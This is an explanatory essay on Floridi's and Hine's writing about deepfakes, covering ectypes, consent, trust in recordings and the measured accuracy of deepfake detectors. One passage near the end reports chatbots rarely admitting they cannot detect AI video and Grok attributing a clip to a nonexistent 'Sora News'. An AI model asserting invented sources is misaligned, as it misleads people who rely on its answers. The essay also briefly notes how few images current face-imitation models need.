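# Luciano Floridi and Emmie Hine on deepfakes: authenticity, trust and China's rules for synthetic media

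## The lab, the two papers and what counts as a deepfake

A deepfake is an image, sound recording or video made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do things they never said or did. The name combines "fake" with "deep learning", a kind of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on examples. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) trace the word to November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual material, using software to swap in the faces of people who had not consented. Synthetic media is a wider term for text, images, sound and video that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. For example, a studio that uses AI to make an actor look thirty years younger is producing synthetic media.

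The philosopher Luciano Floridi has written two short texts about deepfakes, the second with Emmie Hine, a researcher on technology policy. In the first, from August 2018, Floridi asks what "original" and "authentic" still mean once software can imitate a painter's style or a speaker's voice, and whether digital technology can restore the confidence it weakens. In the second, from July 2022, he and Hine ask how much online freedom would be lost under China's draft rules for synthetic media, which were meant to protect social stability. A research group at Oxford also loosely connects the two texts.

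### The Digital Ethics Lab

The Oxford Internet Institute (2017), the University of Oxford's department for the study of the internet and society, launched the Digital Ethics Lab, or DELab, on 17 May 2017. Floridi, then the institute's professor of philosophy and ethics of information, led it. The lab's stated purpose was to identify and enlarge the benefits of digital innovation and to avoid or reduce its risks. Its long list of fields included algorithms, big data, cyberconflicts, e-health, surveillance and virtual reality. Deepfakes were not on it, since the word only appeared six months later, but the list did include the related topics of "information quality" and "persuasive technologies". Floridi's remarks at the launch already contain the outline of the 2018 text. He warned that mistakes about digital technology may be hard to reverse, "especially when confidence and trust are undermined",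 but also said that technology "can and must help solve social and environmental problems".

The end of the lab is harder to date than its beginning. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* page says he was director from May 2017 to June 2021 and remained a professor there until July 2023, when he left to found the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. But Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023), a notice from the Oxford college where he was a fellow, still called him the lab's director in June 2023. Mökander and Ziosi (2022), in *The 2021 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, collected chapters by authors who were all members of the lab, according to the publisher. The next volume in the series, edited by Francesca Mazzi and published in June 2023, carries the name of a "Digital Governance Research Group" instead. Mazzi's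 biography in that volume places the group at the Oxford Internet Institute, while the *Members* page of the Centre for Digital Ethics, a University of Bologna centre to which Floridi also belongs, places it at Exeter College. The lab probably gave way to the research group some time after mid-2021, with some of the same people, and the college was probably repeating an old title.

The lab's programme continued after the lab itself ended. The Yale center's aim, as quoted in Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*, repeats the Oxford lab's almost word for word. Mariarosaria Taddeo, the lab's deputy director according to Cyber Security Oxford's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* page, stayed at the Oxford Internet Institute and leads a group there on digital ethics and defence technologies. Floridi now holds chairs at both Yale and Bologna, according to ISSNAF's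 *Luciano Floridi*, a 2026 interview with a foundation for Italian scholars in North America.

The 2018 text is more closely tied to the lab than the 2022 one. Floridi was the lab's director at the time of the 2018 text, but he listed his affiliations as the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, and did not mention the lab. By the time of the 2022 text, he had been out of the director's post for a year, according to the institute's record. Hine had finished a master's degree at Oxford in August 2021 and worked as a software developer at Ab Initio, a company in Lexington, Massachusetts, from that September until September 2022, according to the CV on the University of Bologna's *Emma Elizabeth Hine* page.

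Hine wrote a chapter for the lab's 2021 yearbook, on Australia's law about payments from platforms to news publishers, which makes her a member by the publisher's description. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022), a longer article published that June, still lists her at the Oxford Internet Institute, and lists him both there and at Bologna. The 2022 commentary on deepfakes can fairly be described as the work of the lab's former director and one of its contributors, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was a lab publication. Hine later began a doctorate at Bologna and KU Leuven and joined Floridi's center at Yale as a research associate, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Emmie Hine*.

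### An editor's letter and a commentary

*Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes and a Future of Ectypes* (Floridi, 2018) is a five-page editor's letter in *Philosophy & Technology*, a journal Floridi had edited since 2010. It has nine references and no experiment, and it briefly discusses forged Vermeers, a suspicious painting on eBay and a computer-made Rembrandt. Floridi mainly proposes the word "ectype" for copies that keep a genuine link to their source. He discusses deepfakes in part of one paragraph near the end and mentions them again when he turns to remedies.

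The 2021 reprint, in a volume on AI ethics that Floridi edited, added an abstract. In the abstract, Floridi (2021) sets out the concept of the ectype, which he now calls the "digital ectype", but mentions neither the threat from deepfakes nor the hope of repair. He apparently saw the concept as the letter's contribution and deepfakes as the reason to introduce it. Readers who want a theory of deepfakes from the letter will have to work out much of it themselves.

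The commentary, *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability* (Hine and Floridi, 2022), is even shorter, at three pages in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Hine and Floridi assessed China's rules while they were still a draft. They judged that China was moving ahead of the European Union and the United States, and that the draft would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability, which might reduce online freedoms. They also concluded that the Chinese Communist Party is prepared to protect itself against the particular threats of new technologies.

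Hine had studied Chinese and computer science, and her master's thesis examined American and Chinese AI policy. For the June article, she and Floridi compared policy documents from both countries, many of them available only in Chinese, by reading them and counting which words each document favoured. They also stated there the ethical position from which they judge, a pluralism that treats some values as desirable everywhere and leaves cultures room to interpret others differently. Anyone assessing the drawbacks of a Chinese rule needs some such position, because what counts as a drawback depends on whose values are applied.

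### Whether a deepfake has to deceive

Both titles include the word "deepfake", but neither uses it in quite the sense given at the start. In 2018 Floridi used "Deepfake", capitalised and singular, to mean "a set of techniques used to synthesise new visual products". He introduced it as a case of cheating, just after saying that with ectypes people usually know what they are dealing with. In the same letter he discussed a synthetic recording of John F. Kennedy's voice reading a speech that Kennedy did not live to deliver, but he did not call it a deepfake. Four years later, Hine and Floridi used "deepfake" in their title and "synthetic content", a much broader term, in their abstract.

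The loose usage hides a disagreement about whether a deepfake has to deceive. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute for Safer Internet Day 2024, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation, defined a deepfake as media that recreates a person's appearance or voice using deep learning, without requiring deception. By her definition, the Kennedy recording is a deepfake if it was made with deep learning. If deception is required, the recording is not a deepfake as long as everybody knows that a machine is speaking.

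Liu and colleagues tried to find out which view prevails among researchers. They searched Google Scholar for "deepfake" together with "artificial intelligence", took the thousand most relevant of about 17,200 results, and kept 826 peer-reviewed papers in English. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to extract or infer each paper's definition and sort it by three features: whose identity the technique changes, whether the purpose is deceptive, and whether the change is wholesale or limited to particular attributes. They then rechecked by hand 120 papers where the model's reasoning did not match its answer.

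Of the papers, 167 had no clear definition, a surprising share for a technical literature. The study places 624 (94.7%) of the remaining 659 under deceptive purposes and 110 (16.7%) under non-deceptive ones. Since a paper could count under both, the figures imply that 75 papers covered both purposes, 549 only deceptive ones and 35 only non-deceptive ones. The last group grew from no papers in 2018 and 2019 to five of 168 in the next two years and 29 of 460 from 2022 to 2024.

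These numbers are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of what they think the word means. Someone who builds a detector will naturally write about fraud, without necessarily believing that deepfakes are deceptive by definition. The coding also leans towards deception. The study's appendix summarises one 2018 definition as videos that realistically swap faces and are difficult to distinguish from real content, and another, from 2019, as AI-generated face images that appear realistic. Neither summary mentions intent to mislead, yet the model classified both as deceptive. The 94.7% is therefore best taken as an upper estimate. Even so, the definitions vary, and at least 110 papers allow for deepfakes that fool nobody.

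Wachter's side has a practical argument in its favour. A clip can begin as labelled satire and later circulate as a hoax after someone crops out the label, and it would be odd to say that it only then became a deepfake. A definition without intent also leaves open whether a given deepfake wrongs anyone, which is the question an ethicist wants to ask. The drawback is that the word then covers harmless things but still sounds like an accusation. Similarly, Liu and colleagues want legal rules that separate deceptive uses from disclosed ones, and they criticise lawmakers for treating deepfakes as a single category.

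### How much material a deepfake needs

Floridi made one factual claim in 2018 that is now out of date. He noted that the software was free and that there was already an app, but said that people who were not public figures ran a lower risk because "large databases are needed to instruct the software". That reasoning was sound at the time. A face-swapping program had to learn a face from a great many pictures of it, and only public figures such as actresses and politicians had that many pictures available. The makers of the Kennedy recording had used 831 of his speeches and interviews.

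By 2025 the amount of data needed had fallen sharply. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute examined the metadata of thousands of downloadable image models on two popular repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai. They identified almost 35,000 whose purpose was to depict an identifiable person. People often make such models by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They take a general image generator that can already depict people, leave its parameters unchanged, and train a small set of additional ones to steer it towards one individual. This takes as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped home computer has.

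The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Women made up 96% of the targets, and many of the models were presented as tools for making sexual imagery. These findings fit Floridi's earlier remark, made in passing in his letter, that typical deepfakes were pornographic and regularly involved women's faces. Hawkins and colleagues counted models, not the images people made with them, so their study is better evidence of how easy deepfakes have become to make than of how often people make them. After the study appeared, Civitai announced that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, according to a note dated 27 May 2025 on the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

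One picture can now be enough to make a video of a person talking. *Proxy Avatar Meets Low-Rank Caching* (2026), a paper on animating portraits with controllable emotion, distinguishes older methods, which need fresh training for every subject, from "one-shot" methods, which can animate a face they were not trained on. The older methods can still achieve high fidelity for the person they were trained on. *AudioLift* (October 2026) describes a system that turns a single image and a sound recording into a moving, speaking, three-dimensional head. Most of its listed examples use openly licensed photographs of faces, but others use paintings. Van Gogh's 1887 self-portrait is paired with English speech, and Petrus Christus's portrait of a young woman, painted around 1470, is paired with a recording in Swahili.

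Floridi's premise that deepfakes need large databases still holds in a sense, because developers train the one-shot systems on large collections of audio and video. But those recordings are of other people, and the trained model needs hardly anything from the person it imitates. His inference about private individuals therefore does not follow. Public figures may well remain the more frequent targets, since more people have a motive to fake them, but a shortage of pictures no longer protects anyone who has a profile photograph online.

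## Ectypes: when a copy is partly genuine

Floridi opens his 2018 letter by contrasting replicas with forgeries. A museum shop that sells copies of the Mona Lisa cheats nobody, since everyone knows that Leonardo did not paint them. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren passed off his own paintings as Vermeers, and they sold for $60 million, according to Floridi. Replicas and forgeries both imitate, but they differ in what people claim about them. On this first account, an artefact is authentic if it is what people claim it is.

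A small change in how a replica is described can make it a fake. Many good replicas of *Lodge on Lake Como*, by the nineteenth-century Danish painter Carl Frederik Peder Aagaard, circulate online, and Floridi sees nothing wrong with them. But one became a fake in 2016, when someone listed it on eBay as an unsigned "original".

### Separating source from process

This account works as long as establishing a work's source also establishes how it was made. Rembrandt normally painted the portraits he conceived, so a buyer who had established the source had established the method too. Floridi claims that digital technology separates source from process. The source, or archetype, is for example what the artist had in mind. The process is the style, method or procedure that leads from there to the finished object.

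He was applying an idea from *Digital's Cleaving Power and Its Consequences* (Floridi, 2017), which argued that digital technology "cuts and pastes" reality, splitting features of the world that people had thought inseparable and joining others. He chose the verb "cleave" because it means both to split and to cling. For example, people used to be present only where they were located, but someone sitting in a coffee shop can now be present on a Facebook page. Conversely, a person's identity and her data have become so closely attached that Europeans now discuss data protection in terms of human dignity.

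Floridi's 2017 examples do not include art, though he invited readers to think of more. The closest is his description of AI as separating successful problem solving from any need for intelligence. A dishwasher does not wash dishes as a person does, but it gets them at least as clean. By the same reasoning, software can produce a convincing seventeenth-century portrait with no painter's idea behind it.

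In art, however, the split is older than this argument suggests. Forgers have always borrowed other people's styles, and an actor who reads out a dead politician's speech gives an old text a new voice. Digital technology has made such separations easier and more exact, which is reason enough to want a vocabulary for the results.

### Two tests and a table

Floridi separates two questions about authenticity, one about an artefact's source and one about the process that produced it. He calls an artefact "original" if it comes from the source it purports to come from, and "authentic" if it is true to that source's own style, method or performance. He calls an artefact that is one but not the other an ectype.

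The word "ectype" comes from Greek and means a copy with a special relation to its archetype. Floridi's example is the impression left by a seal, which gets its shape from the seal. He also mentions the philosopher John Locke, who used "ectypes" for ideas that correspond, somewhat inadequately, to things outside the mind. In both uses, the copy has a real connection to its source but falls short of it.

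Floridi sorts four cases by the two tests:

| Artefact | Original in source? | Authentic in production? |
|---|---|---|
| The *Mona Lisa* | Yes | Yes |
| "Vermeers" painted by van Meegeren | No | No |
| The computer-made Rembrandt | No | Yes, with qualifications |
| Kennedy's undelivered speech in a synthetic voice | Yes | No |

Microsoft and the Rembrandt House Museum in Amsterdam made their "Rembrandt" by analysing the painter's known works. An algorithm identified his most common subject, a white man aged thirty to forty, and the most common traits of such portraits: facial hair, a hat, a collar, dark clothes and a face turned to the right. It then worked out the style and brushstrokes that suited those traits and composed a new picture. A 3D printer built up the surface to approximate the depth and layering of Rembrandt's colour. The picture is not original, because Rembrandt did not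 conceive it, but it is partly genuine because its manner derives from his paintings.

The Kennedy recording, which made headlines in March 2018, is the reverse case. John F. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November 1963 on his way to give a speech at the Dallas Trade Mart, and the text survived. Software modelled his voice on the 831 recordings and then produced the speech, so only the words come from Kennedy. He is their source only loosely, since presidents have speechwriters, but he had at least adopted the text as his own. As Cavedon-Taylor notes in *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Kennedy would have given that speech, whereas Rembrandt is unlikely ever to have painted that picture.

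The column for authentic production is hard to apply consistently. Van Meegeren also imitated another painter's manner, yet he gets a plain no where Microsoft gets a qualified yes, and Floridi does not explain why. Floridi may think that measuring a painter's works ties the result more closely to the painter than a forger's eye and hand can. Or van Meegeren may get a no because he lied, in which case the column measures honesty as well as method. Even the seal fits awkwardly, because an impression made with the right seal in the usual way would pass both tests.

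The labels have also confused attentive readers. McQueen and Bawden (2020), in *Luciano Floridi and contemporary art practice*, describe an authentic but unoriginal artefact as one that comes from its source by a different method. Floridi uses that description for the opposite kind, although McQueen and Bawden use the terms correctly in a note. Cavedon-Taylor takes "authentic" to mean that a deepfake is openly a deepfake. Floridi is partly to blame, since he first uses "authentic" in its everyday sense and two pages later narrows it to how a thing was made.

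### Harder cases

John Myatt is a forger whose paintings now sell as "genuine fakes" for up to $40,000 each. They fail both tests as works by the painters he imitates, but pass both as Myatts because he painted them. The result depends on whose work a painting is supposed to be, and Floridi's table has no column for that. Elsewhere in his philosophy, Floridi has a tool for this problem, the "level of abstraction", which requires stating in advance which features of a thing matter. McQueen and Bawden explain that this choice also determines which questions one can sensibly ask about it.

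René Magritte painted two copies of *The Flavour of Tears* in 1948 and passed one off as a fake, partly as a surrealist act and partly to make money. For each painting, the answer to both questions is yes, as it is for the Mona Lisa, although he deceived people about one of them.

Floridi also imagines a painter who uses Microsoft's software to produce new works of her own. He says that the results would still be ectypes and that the process would have some authenticity, with qualifications. The source is harder to settle because it depends on how she uses the software, which nobody could tell by looking at the canvas. If she uses it to carry out a picture she already has in mind, the source is hers and the work is close to an ordinary painting, but if she presses a button and keeps whatever appears, the work is in the same category as Microsoft's Rembrandt.

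McQueen and Bawden met the same difficulty in a case that involves no computer. In the 1970s the artist Gordon Matta-Clark bought small, inaccessible slivers of land at New York auctions and kept the deeds, maps and photographs in a box. After his death his widow, Jane Crawford, assembled the material for display, and museums exhibited it as *Fake Estates*. McQueen and Bawden ask whether the result is an ectype and, if so, which kind. The work is authentic but unoriginal if the style is Matta-Clark's and the conception is not, and original but inauthentic if Crawford carried out his plan in her own way. McQueen and Bawden leave the question open because accounts of his intentions conflict, which will often be a problem for a test that depends on what an artist intended.

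The museum shop replica raises a different problem. Floridi insists that an ectype is not just any copy, but his two tests do not exclude ordinary copies. Leonardo conceived the image and a printing press produced the replica, so it seems to pass one test and fail the other, just like the Kennedy recording.

### Where a face-swapped video falls

Floridi's table does not include face-swapped pornography, the typical deepfake in his letter. Such a video fails the test of source because the actress whose face appears in it never did what it shows. The result of the second test depends on what "production" means. If it means a performance, she gave none, and the video fails both tests, as van Meegeren's forgeries do. If it means style or likeness, the video gets the same qualified yes as Microsoft's Rembrandt, because the software derived her face from real pictures of her, much as Microsoft's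 derived brushwork from real Rembrandts.

Neither answer accounts for the second woman, who gave the real performance but whose face the software removed. Cavedon-Taylor summarises a proposal by the philosopher Francesco Pierini that handles such mixtures better. According to Pierini, what it is right to see in the unaltered parts of the image still depends on what was in front of the camera, while in the altered parts it depends on what the maker intended.

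If the qualified yes is correct, the video is the same kind of ectype as a portrait that Floridi calls a masterpiece. The portrait is impressive because the likeness is close, but a close likeness makes the video worse for the actress. The table doesn't reflect this difference.

### The person depicted

Both of Floridi's ectypes imitate men who were long dead and could not object, which may be why he could discuss source and method without asking whether they had agreed. Adrienne de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect though not inherently wrong. She says protection against the manipulation of people's images and voices should count as a moral right, because these are closely tied to their identity. On Cavedon-Taylor's reading of her, someone can violate that right with a deepfake that nobody else ever sees. The depicted person's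 consent is then crucial, and we cannot tell from the answers to Floridi's two questions whether they gave it.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call deepfake pornography "virtual domination" because users order particular women in particular acts as casually as pizza toppings. The figure on the screen is a composite of two women, and its apparent intentions belong to neither of them. Rini and Cohen also describe "illocutionary harm", which is illegitimately forcing people to say things they would rather not say. They imagine a politician whom a viral video shows in an obscene act. Most viewers realise it is probably fake, but they laugh and journalists ask coded questions, until he has to call a press conference to deny it. He has been wronged as a speaker even if everyone believes him.

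Another of Rini and Cohen's examples would fall in the same row of Floridi's table as the Kennedy recording. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of an actress with her girlfriend. The actress had not come out publicly, and she avoided the subject with reporters for several years. Rini and Cohen ask what would have happened if someone had made a deepfake of her announcing that she was a proud lesbian. The content would have been true to what she thought but the performance synthetic, so the table would give it a yes and a no. Unlike Kennedy, who had meant to give his speech, she had chosen to say nothing, and the deepfake would have forced her to confirm or deny the announcement.

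Floridi has a good reply to some of this. The table classifies objects, and he did not offer it as a guide to wrongdoing. What people do with an object has to be judged separately. "With ectypes, we usually know where things stand", he writes, and only then adds that someone could cheat. Deception is a further act, which people can commit with any kind of artefact. Magritte's picture supports him, since it passes both tests and was still used to deceive. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, a paper that draws on the philosophy of honesty, similarly focuses on which of the people involved in a deepfake fail to be honest, and in what ways.

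The reply works for fraud and for much of what Rini and Cohen call "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone uses a stream of slightly altered videos to make a victim distrust her own memory. They cite an experiment in which participants watched doctored footage of themselves cheating at gambling. Participants were willing to confess in writing to something they had not done, and many invented plausible reasons why they might have cheated. Here the harm depends on fooling the victim, or at least making her doubt herself.

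But a pornographic video with the word "deepfake" in its title need not fool anyone, and the woman in it still has grounds for complaint. If deception is the only further act Floridi has in mind, his scheme does not explain such cases. He could add a third test, whether the person depicted consented, much as China's rules require consent for editing faces and voices. That would give the right answer about the video, but he would be conceding that source and process were not enough.

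Consent may matter even where there is no harm. The Oxford philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick argues that deepfakes can wrong people without harming them, by undermining their authority over their own image. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* extends the point to simulations that respond to their users. A person might reasonably care how others depict her and, separately, whether they can use the depiction for company.

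### A second analysis from the lab

Carl Öhman's 2020 paper on deepfake pornography deals with this sort of hidden case. Öhman belonged to the Digital Ethics Lab (*Carl Öhman*, Internet Policy Review), and Floridi supervised his doctorate, according to *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (Malbas, 2019), an interview with Öhman about the paper.

Öhman believes most people would think it wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent, even with a private app that only its owner could ever use. They do not normally think it wrong to have a sexual fantasy about her. This difference is the puzzle he starts from, because both are images built from publicly available information and the deepfake often takes no more work than the fantasy. Nor does he think that the deepfake's existence as a file makes a moral difference by itself.

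Öhman's solution uses Floridi's levels of abstraction. He points out that a hate crime harms both the victim and the victim's group, and that some acts do harm at only one of those levels. A private deepfake may do no direct harm to the woman it depicts. Öhman locates the wrong in the wider practice of deepfake pornography, which is mostly by and for men and depicts women who have not consented. Sexual fantasies can have objectionable content, but he does not regard fantasising itself as a gendered practice.

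Floridi's own method thus supplies an account of wrongdoing that his concept of ectypes lacks. But it uncomfortably implies that the woman in a private deepfake has a complaint only as a member of a group, whereas on de Ruiter's or Kirkpatrick's view she has one of her own. The philosopher Garry Young, whose argument Cavedon-Taylor also reports, tries to solve the puzzle at the level of the individual. He argues that other people could come to see a deepfake, even if they never do, and that this makes it potentially harmful in a way that an idle fantasy is not.

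### Originality and authenticity in 2024

Floridi returned to these concepts six years later, when he edited three special issues of *American Philosophical Quarterly* on the ethics of AI. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his introduction to the first issue, he lists the future of content among AI's "unprecedented problems". He says philosophers must "reconsider and upgrade" authenticity, originality and creativity, and that extending old solutions is not enough.

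He returns to the two tests there in plainer language, without using the word "ectype". For almost a century, he argues, consumers have judged a T-shirt by its quality and price without caring who made it or how. Now that AI can produce good content quickly and cheaply, people must again consider a thing's source and the process behind it. His example is a page from a diary. Readers may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it, but it "matters profoundly whether Anne Frank or ChatGPT wrote it".

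The emphasis has shifted since 2018, when Floridi admired Microsoft's Rembrandt and bet that it would be quite expensive at auction. He now says that what counts about the diary page is "who wrote it, why and how". Who and how correspond to the tests of source and process, but why is new. Asking why would have helped with the earlier cases, since purpose is a large part of what separates the Kennedy recording from a face-swapped video. Elsewhere in the introduction, under copyright and intellectual property, Floridi calls deepfakes "hyper-realistic digital falsifications" and mentions the threat to individual rights and reputations, but he does not connect this to his remarks on authenticity.

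## Whether digital tools can repair the trust they damage

Floridi's 2018 letter sorts copies by source and process, then ends with a short argument about trust. He writes that digital technologies "seem to undermine our confidence" in the genuineness of what we see and hear, but claims that "what the digital breaks it can also repair". He proposes two tools. AI systems can help to expose forgeries among existing artefacts. A blockchain or something like it could record the history of new artefacts from the start, because originality and authenticity depend partly on provable continuity between a source and its product. He also lists education, "new sensitivities" and the right legal framework, but develops none of them.

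Floridi compares repairing trust to the endless struggle between computer viruses and antivirus software, which makes his claim more modest than it first sounds. Antivirus programs have not got rid of viruses, but they have kept computers usable. By that standard, his two tools succeed if people can rely on recordings for ordinary purposes, even if some fakes go undetected.

### How much trust there was to lose

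Most of what we know about public events comes from what other people tell us. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep this testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false account. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then resigned within weeks of the release of a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, people speak carefully because a recording might exist.

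Rini's main fear is that people will stop believing genuine recordings, rather than that they will believe fakes. Each public dispute over whether a damaging recording is real would make people trust the next one less, until a recording counted for no more than the word of whoever made it and could no longer be used to check what anyone says. Something like this had already happened in Gabon in late 2018, when President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, appeared in a video that some opponents said was machine-made. The video was probably genuine, but according to Rini the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

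The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote criticizes the more dramatic versions of this story in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*. He argues that trust in photographs has always depended on a social practice as well as on the camera. Photographers, editors and publishers mostly followed certain norms and punished people who broke them. Deepfakes make that practice less reliable, but it never kept out all fakes. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold portraits with ghosts in them, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of Communards and sold the results as pictures of real atrocities.

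American newspapers went on faking pictures for decades. On Habgood-Coote's account, the practice declined because press photographers turned "faker" into an insult and built a professional identity around not faking pictures. He therefore thinks writers on deepfakes, including Floridi, have paid too much attention to technical remedies. This is a little harsh on Floridi, who did mention education and law, but it is fair given how little space he gave them.

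In *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, a 2023 article in *Synthese*, Crippen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Deepfakes do harm largely because people believe that photographs capture actual events. Before photography, people had good reason to doubt both pictures and written reports, and Crippen thinks we must become sceptical of all images again, which he calls "a decidedly old turn".

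The history shows that trust can survive a great deal of faking, but it is less reassuring about how quickly trust recovers. The recovery in newspapers depended on editors and a profession, and most uploads to social platforms pass through neither. Habgood-Coote also took comfort from the fact that deepfakes were "superbly janky" and needed large sets of images, but a single picture can now be enough. Rini has a good answer to the comparison with photographs, too. She told Zan Boag in an interview for *New Philosopher* that when cheap photo editing arrived in the 1990s, video was already taking over as the check on disputed claims; nothing comparable exists to check video.

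In *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, Matthews warns that general doubt can harden into "intellectual cynicism", a habit of distrusting videos and no longer trying to learn from them. As a remedy, he proposes a trained sensitivity to the merits and faults of online content, which is perhaps what Floridi's "new sensitivities" would look like if someone developed them in detail.

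Floridi's first premise therefore holds in a moderate form. Deepfakes weaken a kind of evidence that was useful but never perfect, and they also damage social norms that software cannot restore by itself.

### What detectors can do

Floridi's main evidence that fakes can be detected came from art. In 2017 Ahmed Elgammal, Yan Kang and Milko Den Leeuw analysed more than 80,000 strokes from 300 digitised drawings, mostly by Picasso, Matisse and Schiele. Their neural networks attributed single strokes to the right artist with 70 to 90% accuracy and whole drawings with more than 80%. In most settings, the networks detected every fake. Floridi also cited a 2018 method that detected fake videos of faces by analysing their blinking.

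Picasso's way of drawing a line is fixed, but the developers of deepfake software can correct the blinking once they know that detectors look for it. Rini quotes the forensics expert Hany Farid, who warned that forgers can use the tools that make convincing fakes to modify a fake until it gets past detection. In one of her imagined scandals, rival experts argue on television about whether an algorithm could have produced a politician's partial blink.

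Detectors have improved since 2018, but so have the fakes. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images and scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing would score 50%. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60%, and the worst scored 50%.

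Detectors also struggle with Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lose roughly half their AUC on it, which would reduce even a perfect score to the level of guessing. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, give the original accuracy figures as 61 to 69% for three open-source detectors and 82% for the best commercial one. They then raised one of the open-source methods to 81% just by choosing better training settings. Some of the poor results may therefore be due to how people set up the detectors rather than to limits of the methods.

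Compression is one reason deepfakes are hard to detect. Platforms shrink files to save storage and bandwidth, and *Bridging the Gap* (2025) explains that this degrades the faint traces on which detectors rely. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a video benchmark, found that detectors' performance on whole videos fell by an average of 2.2% under moderate compression and 7.5% under stronger compression.

Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, compared 36 detectors on the same 100 images, most of them small and heavily compressed. They chose the images to be difficult. Of these, 79 were fake and 21 genuine. The five commercial services differed enormously:

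| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 |

The low catch rates are partly due to the high score an image needed before a detector would label it fake. TruthScan and Hive both had an AUC of at least 90%, so they usually scored fakes higher than real images, but most of the fakes still fell below that threshold. Lowering it would catch more fakes but also produce more false alarms.

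The hardest fakes in this test were genuine photographs edited with the AI tools on a phone. Only a small region of such a picture is synthetic, so a score for the whole image leans towards "real". In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with detectors trained only on fully synthetic images. On one large set of partly edited pictures, their best detector reached an AUC of 86%, while several older methods scored between 47 and 50%. Detection worked well for medium and large edits, but with some of the newest editing tools in their data, the altered area averaged only 5.5% of the picture.

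A yes-or-no verdict is also of limited use for partly edited pictures. At best, a detector can show that software generated some part of a file, which is close to Floridi's question about process. He suggested running the Kennedy recording through such a system to see whether it would identify an ectype. A good detector should flag the voice, but it could not show that Kennedy meant to speak those words.

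Many people will ask a chatbot instead of using a specialised detector. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked three chatbots about AI-generated videos. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 10% of Gemini's and 13% of Grok's included a statement that the chatbot could not detect such material. Some of the videos still carried the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Decoder reports that Grok failed to identify these as AI-generated in 30% of tests and ChatGPT in 7.5%, while Gemini identified them all. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist.

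### Why most alarms can be false

A fairly accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it flags a file. Suppose, for illustration, that people upload a million files to a platform and 1% of them are synthetic. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 synthetic files, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are right. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of the genuine files.

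The result depends heavily on how common synthetic files are. If they make up 10% of uploads, the same detector is right two times out of three. That share may be realistic for some subjects. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes. They used a broad European definition that does not require an intention to deceive.

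The tests described above provide little evidence about whether a detector's false alarms are rare enough. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures would still make no mistakes on 21 of them about a third of the time, so the three perfect scores in the table are weak evidence.

False alarms matter especially for Floridi's argument because they flag genuine material. Anyone who wants to dismiss an embarrassing video can point to the flag, so too many false alarms would increase the distrust that Rini describes. People also need a way to contest mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 13 platforms that said they labelled AI material automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal wrong labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels from its new internal detector.

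Even accurate detection would not settle every dispute. Rini points out that corrections rarely reach as many people as the original fake, and that people often believe them less readily.

### Registers and signatures

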